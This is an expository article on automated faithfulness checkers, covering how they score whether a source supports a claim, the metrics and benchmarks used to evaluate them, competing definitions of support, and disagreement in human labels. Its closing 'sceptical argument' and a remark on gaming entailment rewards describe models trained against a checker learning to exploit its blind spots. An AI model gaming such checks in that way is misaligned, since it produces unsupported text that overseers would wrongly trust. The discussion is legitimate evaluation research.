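# Do automated faithfulness checkers measure whether a source supports a claim?

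## What a faithfulness checker does and where it is used

A faithfulness checker is a program that takes a source and a claim and returns a verdict on whether the source supports the claim. Vendors also sell such programs as groundedness detectors or hallucination detectors. Developers need them because language models write fluent sentences that add to or contradict the text they are working from. *TRUE* (2022), a study that compared twelve automatic ways of finding such errors, gives a typical case: a news article reports that the activist Phyllis Schlafly has died aged 92, but the machine-written summary gives her age as 87. Developers use checkers to score models, to guard deployed systems against such errors, and to provide rewards in training.

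Support is different from truth. As Belikova and Rykov note in *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, a true claim can have no basis in the source, and a claim that follows from the source can be false because the source is wrong. A checker's verdict should depend only on support. But supported claims also tend to share words with their source and to be true, so a program that detected only shared words and truth would still be right much of the time. The central question about checkers is how much of their accuracy comes from detecting these instead of support.

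### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a chatbot is given this source: "The town library on Mill Street opened in 1934. The library closed in March 2019 for roof repairs and reopened in June 2020." The chatbot writes, "The library reopened in 2021, having closed for more than a year for repairs that cost two million pounds."

The first step is to break the answer into claims, often with the help of another language model. This answer makes three claims. The first is that the library closed for more than a year, which the source supports, since March 2019 to June 2020 is fifteen months. The second is that it reopened in 2021, which the source contradicts. The third is that the repairs cost two million pounds, which the source doesn't mention. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so some pipelines also replace words such as "it" with what they refer to, which researchers call decontextualization.

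How the pipeline splits an answer affects the result. If the splitter had also listed "the library closed for repairs", the share of supported claims would have risen from a third to a half with no change in the answer. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing claim-level scores that come from different splitting rules. Some checkers skip the splitting step. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checkers of the same name, reports that splitting sentences into single facts before checking them raised GPT-4's average accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Its developers therefore treat a whole sentence as one claim, which passes only if the source supports every fact in it.

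Long sources also need to be split. *SummaC* (2021), by Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, splits the source into single sentences because the entailment models it uses were trained on pairs of sentences and failed on documents of fifty sentences or more. The paper gives the example of a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. The model assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment when it compared the two texts as wholes. When it compared one pair of sentences at a time, it found no sentence in the document that supported the summary's last sentence.

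The checker then scores every pairing of a chunk with a claim. For the library, with each source sentence as a chunk, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Closed for more than a year | Reopened in 2021 | Repairs cost two million pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source sentence | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second source sentence | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Highest score | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
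| Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 | supported | unsupported | unsupported |

The third row applies the rule that most chunking checkers share. If D₁ to D_K are the chunks of a source D, and s is the score for a single pair, then

score(D, c) = max over k of s(D_k, c)

Using the maximum makes sense if one supporting passage is enough, but this assumes that a single passage can contain all the support a claim needs. The claim "the library was more than eighty years old when it closed" follows from the two source sentences together but from neither alone, so a checker that scores them separately has no good basis for passing it.

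A threshold turns the score into a verdict. *MiniCheck* uses the midpoint of the scale, 0.5, for every kind of text. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset using labelled examples, which isn't possible for new documents without labels. The verdict is "unsupported" both when the source contradicts a claim and when it doesn't mention it. *MiniCheck* dropped the separate "contradiction" label because contradictions are rare in its test data.

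The last step combines the results for individual claims into a result for the whole answer. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025), a re-examination of five checkers, takes the minimum, so an answer passes only if all its claims pass. SummaC takes the mean. In an example from *SummaC*, the best scores for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their mean of 0.67 passes a threshold of 0.5, although a third of the summary has no support, while their minimum of 0.04 fails. *TRUE* suggests using the minimum to catch single small errors in mostly faithful texts, but notes that this also makes more faithful texts fail.

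### Counting the errors

To test a checker, researchers run it on claims that people have already labelled and count four outcomes. Suppose that a thousand claims go in and that the source supports nine hundred of them:

| | Checker passes the claim | Checker flags the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 855 true positives | 45 false negatives | 900 |
| Unsupported | 50 false positives | 50 true negatives | 100 |

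The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of supported claims that the checker passes, here 855/900, or 95%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, here 50%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsupported claims that it passes, which is 1 − TNR, or 50%.

Plain accuracy is 90.5%, but a program that passed everything would get 90%. Most benchmarks therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, which is 72.5% for this checker and 50% for the program that passes everything. Laban and colleagues chose it because the share of faithful summaries in their six datasets ranged from 6% to 91%. Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, rescales balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J)/2. J is 0.45 here and zero for a checker whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the source supports the claim.

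Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make different kinds of errors. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of supported claims and flagged 53% of unsupported ones. Another checker had the same balanced accuracy, but with the two rates nearly reversed. Someone screening medical summaries would choose a different checker from someone trying to avoid false alarms.

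Unlike these figures, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. An AUC of 0.5 means the ordering is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Papers often multiply the AUC by 100. A high AUC shows that a good threshold exists for the dataset, but the user still has to find it.

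### Where the score comes from

Checkers use different methods to arrive at a score such as 0.93 for one pair of texts and 0.03 for another. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) sort the main checkers into four families by method: natural language inference, question answering, models trained for the task, and prompted language models.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, the probability of entailment can serve as a faithfulness score. SummaC computes this score for every pair of one source sentence and one summary sentence. Its default NLI model was trained on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs made by crowd workers, and VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia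 revisions. The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these across the summary. Laban and colleagues worried that the highest score could be an outlier, so they built a second version, SummaC-Conv. It sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into fifty bins and passes the histogram through a small learned layer, trained on 10,000 artificial examples.

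Entailment models did not look promising for this job at first. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) used five of them to choose among alternative summaries of news articles, with the same maximum-then-mean rule that SummaC-ZS later used. On a validation sample where the summariser's own first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time, two models increased the error rate, two reduced it slightly, and one built on BERT, then a new language model, reduced it to 28.0%. No BERT checker was available for the final test, which instead used an older model, ESIM, and incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. The paper concluded that off-the-shelf NLI models were not ready, which is fair for four of the five but slightly too harsh for BERT. A year later, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compared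 automatic scores with human judgments of one-sentence news summaries. Entailment scores had a moderate correlation with the faithfulness labels, 0.431, but it was by far the highest of the set. ROUGE-1, a standard measure of words shared with a reference summary, reached 0.197, and a question-answering method 0.044. SummaC-Conv then reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on six summary datasets, five points above the best earlier method. *TRUE* compared methods on eleven datasets that also covered dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrase. An NLI model with eleven billion parameters averaged an AUC of 81.5 and SummaC-ZS 81.4, and the study recommended NLI as one of two starting points for further work.

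Its other recommendation was question answering. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) describes a checker of the same name that picks out the names and nouns in a summary and generates a question that each one answers. It then puts the question to the source and measures how many words the two answers share. From "the library reopened in 2021" it might generate "When did the library reopen?", get "June 2020" from the source, and correctly score zero. A question about the cost of the repairs would come back as unanswerable. The claim about a closure of more than a year is harder to check, because the source never uses those words and a correct answer in different words scores zero. Scialom and colleagues give the example of "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics". The final QuestEval score also includes a term for how much of the source's important content the summary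 covers, so a short, faithful summary can lose marks. They trained the system on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD-v2 and NewsQA, and on no NLI data. It averaged 71.4 in *TRUE*. A related method called Q² did much better, at 80.7, but it uses an NLI model to compare the two answers.

AlignScore belongs to the third family, models trained for the task. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) reports that AlignScore's developers trained RoBERTa, a moderately sized language model, on 4.7 million examples from seven existing tasks, including NLI, all recast as pairs of a context and a claim. At run time, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), scores each sentence of the answer against every chunk, and averages the sentences' highest scores. Wang and colleagues cleaned the training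 data, kept about a tenth of it, and got a better checker.

The MiniCheck models were trained on a smaller and more deliberately constructed dataset. The developers started with human-written claims and had GPT-3.5 break each one into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish it only when combined. For "the library closed for more than a year", the pair could be "the doors shut in March 2019" and "readers came back in June 2020". GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the pairs, and other documents with one sentence missing, which no longer support the claim. The same claim appears with a document that supports it and a nearly identical one that does not, so a model cannot infer the label from the claim's wording alone. The developers also created examples from real documents by deleting their sentences one at a time.

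This gave 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, an NLI dataset of examples that existing models got wrong, and trained Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on the combined set. The resulting checker, MiniCheck-FT5, averaged 74.7% on the developers' benchmark. A checker with the same base model, trained on 163,000 ANLI examples and no synthetic ones, averaged 61.4%. Most of that gap must come from the choice of data, which suggests that generic entailment examples teach a model only part of what checking requires.

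An LLM judge needs no training set of its own. The developer writes a prompt that contains the source and the claim and asks a general model for a verdict or a score. Ramprasad and Wallace did this with GPT-4o-mini and a ready-made prompt template. The model's ability to judge comes from its general training, which also gives it knowledge about the world unrelated to the source. Judges were expensive in 2024. Running GPT-4 over the 13,000 claims of the *MiniCheck* test set cost $107, compared with 24 cents for MiniCheck-FT5.

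| Checker | Basis of the score | Data for this purpose | NLI data included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | Entailment probability for pairs of sentences | MNLI and VitaminC; SummaC-Conv adds 10,000 synthetic examples | Yes |
| QuestEval | Shared words between two answers | SQuAD-v2 and NewsQA | No |
| AlignScore | Learned alignment between chunk and sentence | 4.7 million examples from seven tasks | Yes, as one task of seven |
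| MiniCheck-FT5 | Learned support score | 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI | Yes |
| LLM judge | Reply to a prompt | None | None added |

Three of the five checkers were trained on NLI data, so a flaw in how people built those datasets could carry over to these checkers.

A probe is another kind of detector, a small classifier that takes the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) and predicts whether the output is a hallucination. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sixteen detectors, classes probes among the methods that require access to a model's internals, so they can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. The benchmark's labels record whether a response agrees with a reference answer. A probe that does well on them predicts correctness, whereas a faithfulness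 checker is meant to judge whether a source supports a claim.

### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

Since 2024, developers have been able to compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced by *MiniCheck* that has a public leaderboard. It initially combined ten existing human-labeled datasets, covering news summaries, meeting transcripts, Wikipedia sentences, and answers from search engines and chatbots. An eleventh was added later. Nearly all the claims are model output without errors inserted by hand.

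On the original test set, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% balanced accuracy, MiniCheck-FT5 74.7% and AlignScore 70.4%. SummaC-Conv, which had scored highest on its own benchmark three years earlier, averaged 62.1%, below the simpler SummaC-ZS at 67.9%. Part of the drop may be due to the single fixed threshold, and part to texts unlike the news summaries on which its developers had tested it. Scores also varied widely between datasets. GPT-4 scored 87.8% on one and 59.2% on ExpertQA, where no checker in the comparison reached 61%.

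In January 2025 Godbole and Jia reported that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger open model from the MiniCheck series, scored 77.4% on the benchmark's validation data and GPT-4-turbo scored 76.2%. These were the top two models on the leaderboard when the open model came out. Even at 77.4%, the average error rate over supported and unsupported claims is more than a fifth. Both models date from 2024, and general models have improved a great deal since, so these scores describe checkers at the start of 2025, and a judge built on a model from late 2026 could score higher. A newer judge's score on a different benchmark would not show whether checkers have improved. Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, and that two scores are comparable only if the labels, units and texts are sufficiently alike.

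### Where checkers run

Evaluation is the oldest use of faithfulness checkers and one of the uses that require the most checks. *MiniCheck* counts 26 to 41 facts in a biography of 110 to 150 words, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 verdicts. Public rankings have since used such measurements to compare models. Google's FACTS Leaderboard, the subject of Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, ranks them by factuality.

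In a deployed product, the checker tests the model's output before the reader sees it. It is most commonly used in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. The fetched documents serve as the source, and the product can withhold or flag any statement that fails the check. Citation checking works the same way, with the cited page as the source, and LLM-AggreFact includes a set of Wikipedia sentences paired with the pages they cite. Checking matters more with agents. Belikova and Rykov point out that when one program's output enters another's memory or triggers a tool, a single unsupported statement can spread through the whole system before any person sees it. Li and colleagues also list guardrails for agents among the current applications of hallucination detectors.

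Checkers can also be used to choose among candidate summaries. Maynez and colleagues had four systems summarise the same articles and kept the summary of each article with the highest entailment score. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system, though they shared less wording with the human-written summaries. Maynez and colleagues added that such a score is easy to game, since a document always entails its own first sentence.

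Besides choosing among finished texts, a checker can help train a model to write texts that score well. A summariser from 2018 had an entailment score as part of its reward, and one from 2019 used question answering. Maynez and colleagues observed that neither team measured whether the reward had made the summaries more faithful. Speed matters in this use because training runs the checker repeatedly. On one graphics processor, SummaC-Conv processed 433 documents a minute and QuestEval processed 23.

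## What it means for a source to support a claim, and what human labels record

Every accuracy figure for a checker measures its agreement with human labels. The labelers took their idea of support from written guidelines or from their own sense of the word. The main meanings of support are logical entailment, textual entailment and attribution, and none of them is the same as truth.

### Four relations between a source and a claim

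In formal logic, a source entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible world in which the source is true. For example, "The library closed in March 2019 and reopened in June 2020" entails that the library was shut for more than a year. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, a philosophical review of possible definitions, explain why this one is poorly suited to practical work. A self-contradictory text is true in no possible world, so it entails every claim. A long report that gave two different opening years for the library would entail that the repairs cost two million pounds, even if it never mentioned repairs.

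Logical entailment also ignores how hard a conclusion is to derive. The axioms of set theory entail that every whole number above one is either prime or a product of primes in exactly one way, but a list of those axioms wouldn't help someone who searched online to find out whether this is true. In other cases the definition is too narrow. "There are Algerians in Paris" doesn't logically entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country.

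Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini proposed a looser relation for the PASCAL challenges, a series of competitions in recognising textual entailment. They defined a text as entailing a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, given common knowledge of language and the world (quoted in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019, *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*). Dagan and his co-authors called the definition immature and expected it to change.

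Korman and colleagues tried to settle the definition by looking for counterexamples. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" will infer that she is reading something, but the sentence doesn't support that claim. The inference therefore has to start from what the text states, or a source would "entail" anything its readers already believed. "John entered a million-ticket raffle" makes it most likely true that John lost, but it leaves open who won, so they dropped the reference to probability. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" supports the claim that Charles has no morbid fear of bathing, although hardly any reader would think of it, so the definition can't require that readers actually make the inference. Under their final definition, a text entails a hypothesis for a given group of readers if a typical member of the group would be justified in inferring what the hypothesis states from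 what the text states.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a relation for machine-written text called Attributable to Identified Sources. The system must supply a passage P with its statement s. The statement is attributable if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Annotators apply this test to a version of the statement that can be understood without the conversation. If a chatbot answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old", the annotator tests "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A reply about "the band", in a conversation that has mentioned no band, can't be interpreted and so fails whatever the source contains. The time of the statement also matters, since "George Harrison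 died over 15 years ago" was false in 2005 and is true now.

The fourth relation is factual accuracy, which Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out. They propose measuring source quality separately and combining the two results. A supported claim from a reliable source is probably true, which is the main reason people care about support.

### Kinds of inference or ordinary judgment

In 2005, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch objected to Dagan's definition, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount. They argued that it had to limit how much world knowledge an inference could rely on, and that it had to distinguish kinds of inference it had lumped together, including entailment proper, conventional implicature and conversational implicature. A conventional implicature is a suggestion that a particular word carries beyond what makes the sentence true, as "but" suggests a contrast. A conversational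 implicature is a suggestion that a reader works out from what the writer chose to say. For example, "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have said so.

Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that nobody should prescribe which inferences a text permits. He wanted annotation tasks that feel natural to untrained people, and programs that model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. In an example from his talk abstract for Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision*, a report says that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US. A program should conclude that the US has farming subsidies, which the report never asserts but readers take for granted. Both sides preferred the term "inference" to "entailment"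 because, according to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), the task had moved too far from what linguists mean by entailment.

The field never formally settled the dispute, but in practice it adopted Manning's position. Crowd workers labeled SNLI and MNLI, the two largest early entailment datasets, with light instructions and relied on their own intuitions. This approach yields hundreds of thousands of labels, and the labels can reflect the implicatures that people draw when they read a summary. But without a limit on outside knowledge, an annotator who passes a claim because she knows it is true has made no identifiable mistake. That may be tolerable for entailment in general, but it is a serious problem for faithfulness checking, because a checker is supposed to detect claims that the writer brought in from outside the source.

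Rashkin and colleagues took a middle course, using nine annotators with no background in linguistics but telling them to apply the "according to" test strictly, without further assumptions. The annotators first rated a pilot set of 50 to 100 items, justifying every rating in writing, and the researchers revised the instructions after reading the justifications. The researchers also found that annotators had to judge whether a statement was interpretable before seeing the source. Otherwise, annotators used the source to make sense of a garbled statement and then marked it as clear.

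### Hard cases

On simple claims the three kinds of support agree with each other. The cases below separate them from one another or from truth.

| Source | Claim | Logical entailment | Textual entailment | Attribution | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was born in February 1943; his album came out in November 1968 | He was 25 when it came out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most of the passengers survived | Some passengers died | No | Yes | Doubtful | Depends on the crash |
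| There are Algerians in Paris | There are Algerians in France | No | Yes | Yes, if readers may use geography | Yes |
| Officials recommend approving terms for a housing site | The city will provide the site | No | No | No | Not yet known |
| PLS is an inherited disorder | PLS is a rare disorder | No | No | No | Yes |
| The moon is made of green cheese | The moon is made of cheese | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
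| The library reopened in June 2020 | It reopened in June 2020 after repairs costing two million pounds | No | No | No | Not known |

Even arithmetic, which looks like the easiest of these, can depend on more than the source states. Rashkin and colleagues, who accept claims that take several steps of reasoning, give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader also has to know that the trilogy consists of those three films, and to assume that all three times refer to the version shown in cinemas, which the source says only of the first.

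Implicature can add support or remove it. In the passenger example in the table, readers infer more than logic allows. Korman and colleagues cite a reverse case from the guidelines of the fifth PASCAL challenge, which say that a report that a train accident killed 30 people does not entail that 27 people died. Logically it does, since 30 deaths include 27, but readers presumably take "27 people died" to mean that only 27 did. A checker based on readers' judgments would accept the claim in the first example and reject the one in the second, while a checker based on logic would do the opposite.

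If readers can use background knowledge, whether a source supports a claim depends on who is reading. Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate and FeSO₄·7H₂O are the same compound, so a chemist can go from "the first is green" to "the second is green", and most other people can't. This is why Korman and colleagues tie their definition to a group of readers. The same verdict can therefore be right in a product for chemists and wrong in a product for the public. They also quote a pair from the first PASCAL challenge in which the text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state, and the claim that Yemen's national language is Arabic is officially labeled as entailed. The label would be the same whether the annotator reasoned from "Arab state" to the language or simply knew the answer.

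The housing site is a real case of a dropped hedge, which Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in a dataset of meeting summaries and reported in *Averaging Bias*, a study of human faithfulness labels. The source reported a recommendation to approve a term sheet for a 10.4-acre site, but the summary stated that the city would provide the land. Human annotators passed the sentence. It fails under Rashkin's guidelines, which reject a statement that omits important context or changes even slight details. In the PLS example, from the same study, the source described the disorder as recessive and never mentioned how common it is. The summary added "rare", and human annotators passed that too.

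A false source can still support a claim. People routinely draw inferences from statements they don't believe, as in a proof by contradiction, and someone who says "according to this text, the moon is made of cheese" isn't asserting anything about the moon. Korman and colleagues therefore reject a version of their definition that required readers to be justified in believing the claim. Under that version, no false source could support an absurd claim.

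How partial support is counted has the largest effect on published figures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen language models answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and attach verbatim quotations to their claims. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotations supported all of a claim, some of it or none, or contradicted it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 were almost level on claims with at least partial support, at 98.3% and 97.7%, but GPT-5.4 had full support for 75.6% of its claims and Claude Opus 5 for 37.1%. The researchers then searched the guideline sections that each model had read for better quotations. Full support for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1% for the same claims, because more text counted as the source. LLM-AggreFact counts claims labeled "partially supported" in its component datasets as unsupported.

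### Disagreement that more annotators do not remove

If support is what readers would infer, it matters whether they infer the same things. Dataset builders have usually treated disagreement as noise and kept the majority label. To test that assumption, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five entailment datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. They showed each pair to 50 paid raters, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After excluding unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

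If a pair has one right answer and raters only place the slider imprecisely, their ratings should form a single hump around that answer. If raters understand the pair in two different ways, the ratings should form two humps. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several curves to the rest, then compared how well each predicted the ten. For most pairs, the single curve did as well as the mixture. Where the two differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the unseen ratings better, so the extra humps were not due to chance in who answered. The disagreement persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and when they varied how much context raters saw.

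Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 pairs from SNLI and MNLI for their dataset, ChaosNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, and screened workers with test pairs that almost everyone labels alike. The new majority label differed from the old one in 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These pairs make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, but the real rates may be higher because the researchers did not relabel pairs on which more of the original annotators had agreed.

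Some of the changes are corrections. Three of the five original annotators judged that a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that this doesn't follow. In other cases there is nothing to correct. One premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis says that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty people called this entailed and fifty called it neutral. The models that Nie and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on pairs with high agreement and barely better than guessing on pairs with low agreement. The low-agreement pairs accounted for most of the errors that the models had in common.

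A text can also have a second reading even when most annotators agree on a label. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) reports a pair in which 82 of 100 annotators took technological advancement to entail advancement in electronics, although technology can advance in other ways. The paper also points out that a split vote is ambiguous. A 70–30 split may mean that everyone is about 70% sure, or that 70 people read the sentence one way and 30 another.

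Annotator disagreement limits the accuracy that checkers can be measured to have, because no program can reliably match a label that would change with the next group of annotators. That limit is probably well above the accuracy checkers had reached at the start of 2025. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's average error rate of more than a fifth on LLM-AggreFact is several times the share of labels that ChaosNLI overturned, though the two figures come from different kinds of text. Disagreement is also more likely to explain a checker's errors on borderline claims than its errors on wrong dates.

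### Labels for whole summaries

Judging a whole summary is harder than judging one sentence. A summary is usually defined as faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it, but many benchmarks record a single label for the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou suspected that annotators label a summary faithful when the source supports most, but not all, of its sentences, a tendency they named averaging bias.

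Their four benchmarks lack labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five open-weight language models (Qwen3 in three sizes, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) judge each sentence against the source. They combined the sentence verdicts by taking either the minimum, which is the strict rule, or the mean, and measured which result correlated better with the human label.

The reasoning behind this comparison is mathematical. Suppose that annotators apply the strict rule, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that each of a summary's M sentences has the same probability p of being supported. The minimum then equals the human label every time, and their correlation is 1. The mean has a lower correlation ρ, given by

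ρ² = M·p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

For three sentences and p = 0.9, ρ is about 0.95. So if the mean fits the labels at least as well as the minimum, the annotators did not follow the strict rule.

Judges make mistakes, which affect the minimum more than the mean because one false alarm sets the minimum to zero but only lowers the mean. Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated how many errors the test could tolerate. A judge may be wrong on up to 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN, the news-summary part of LLM-AggreFact, and on up to 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, drawn from the rest of that benchmark. On the other two benchmarks, any judge that does better than chance is accurate enough. The researchers estimated the real error rates by labelling every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark themselves, 492 sentences in all, and all the estimates fell below the limits.

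In a second review, they checked by hand up to 25 summaries per benchmark that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged a sentence.

| Benchmark | Summaries | Judges for which the mean fits better | Qwen3-32B: minimum, mean | Summaries labelled faithful with a sentence that all judges flagged | Flagged sentences that reviewers found unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
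| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 0.39, 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 0.19, 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 0.40, 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.39, 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

One summary that passed said Barcelona were six points clear, but the source said their manager was six games from winning the title. The small gaps on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't rule out that some of their labels came from averaging. In a simulation with a perfect judge, the mean led by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

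HaluEval has the clearest result but is the worst evidence for the hypothesis. Its "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries of CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset, and HaluEval's builders assumed they were faithful without having annotators judge them. The 24 confirmed errors therefore show that reference summaries contain unsupported sentences, but they are not evidence of how annotators combine sentences. Parts of the other benchmarks have a similar problem. For more than a third of AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked individual errors, and the benchmark's builders then applied the strict rule mechanically, failing any summary that contained an error. If a bad sentence still got through, it was because the annotators overlooked it or thought it acceptable, not because they averaged across sentences.

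The reviewers found 54% of the sentences sampled from AggreFact-Other too fragmentary or unclear to label. For two of the judges, the maximum sentence score fitted the human labels even better than the mean did, although the maximum is indefensible as a rule because it passes any summary with a single good sentence. The correlations on this benchmark therefore probably reflect something other than how annotators weigh sentences.

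The error limits are also less secure than the study suggests. According to its text, the confidence intervals for the judges' error rates fall below the limits, but in its appendix every judge's interval on AggreFact-CNN extends above the 17.5% limit, with upper ends between 22% and 26%. The calculation assumes that judges err equally often in both directions, but the prompt instructed them to mark a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. The authors did the reviewing themselves, with the judges' verdicts hidden, but in the second review they labelled only flagged sentences. Some of the confirmed errors are stray web text, such as an invitation to click for Manchester United news, which is unsupported only in a technical sense.

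The study then made the same comparison within single sentences, using two datasets in which people had labelled each sentence. A language model split the sentences into smaller claims, and the mean again fitted the human labels better than the minimum for all five judges on both datasets. But when reviewers checked twenty sentences that people had passed and all five judges had faulted, they confirmed an error in only nine, and traced the other eleven to mistakes by the judges or in the splitting. This is a problem for a method that relies on LLM judges, whose ability to recognise support is itself in doubt.

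The manual checks are therefore the best part of the evidence. They show that annotators for widely used benchmarks passed some texts containing unsupported statements, but not that they did so by averaging support across sentences. A careful annotator who tries to apply the strict rule but occasionally misses a bad sentence would pass a summary with one error more often than a summary with three, so her labels could also track that average. Either way, the labels make rankings of checkers less accurate. A checker that catches an error the annotators missed is marked wrong, and a checker that averages its sentence scores, as SummaC does, may score higher because its results resemble the labels.

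### Four conditions for a measure of support

Labels are imperfect and definitions differ on borderline cases, so it helps to have requirements that don't depend on either. All three relations of support limit how a verdict may change when someone edits the source or the claim. One example is the source about the library, paired with the claim "The library reopened in June 2020".

1. The verdict depends on the source. The claim passes with the original text and fails with a text about the town's swimming pool.
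2. The verdict ignores edits that keep the meaning. "The library opened its doors again in June 2020" passes as well.
3. The verdict reacts to edits that change the meaning. If 2020 becomes 2021 in the claim alone, or in the source alone, the claim fails, although a single digit has changed.
4. The verdict ignores whether the claim is true elsewhere. If 2020 becomes 2021 in both the source and the claim, the claim passes, whatever the real library did.

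A program that counts shared words can meet conditions 1 and 4 but fails 2 and 3. A program that recognises true statements can do well on 2 and often on 3, but it fails 1 and 4. Either program can still score high on a benchmark if few of the examples test the conditions it fails.

Condition 4 allows a checker to use some knowledge of the world. A checker has to know that Paris is in France to see that a source about Algerians in Paris supports a claim about Algerians in France. But it must not use its own information on whether there are Algerians in France. These two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate in practice, because a model learns both from the same text.

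### The sceptical argument

Doubts about faithfulness checkers come from several lines of research, which together make up one argument:

1. Labels for support are partly predictable from cues that have nothing to do with support, such as the wording of the claim on its own.
2. Models trained on those labels learn to use the cues.
3. Faithfulness checkers do the same, so part of their measured accuracy comes from the cues.
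4. A model trained to obtain a checker's approval will exploit whatever the checker cannot see.

If all four premises hold, a checker's accuracy overstates how well it detects support, most of all on text from a model trained against that checker.

A hypothetical example shows how much a cue such as a claim's truth can raise a checker's score. Suppose that 95% of the supported claims in a benchmark are true, and 60% of the unsupported ones. A program that passes every true claim and flags every false one, without reading the sources, would have a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 60%. Its J would be 0.35 and its balanced accuracy 67.5%, which is higher than SummaC-Conv's on LLM-AggreFact.

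Each premise can fail independently. A dataset may contain a cue, such as a dataset artifact, that a model never relies on because the support relation predicts the labels better. But if the cue predicts them equally well, training does not favour support over the cue. A checker's developers can remove a known cue, as the MiniCheck team did with its paired documents. LLM judges avoid the flaws of entailment datasets, but they could rely on their knowledge of the world instead of the source. The fourth premise depends on how strongly a model is trained against the checker. High accuracy on ordinary text offers limited protection, because this training favours the texts on which the checker errs.

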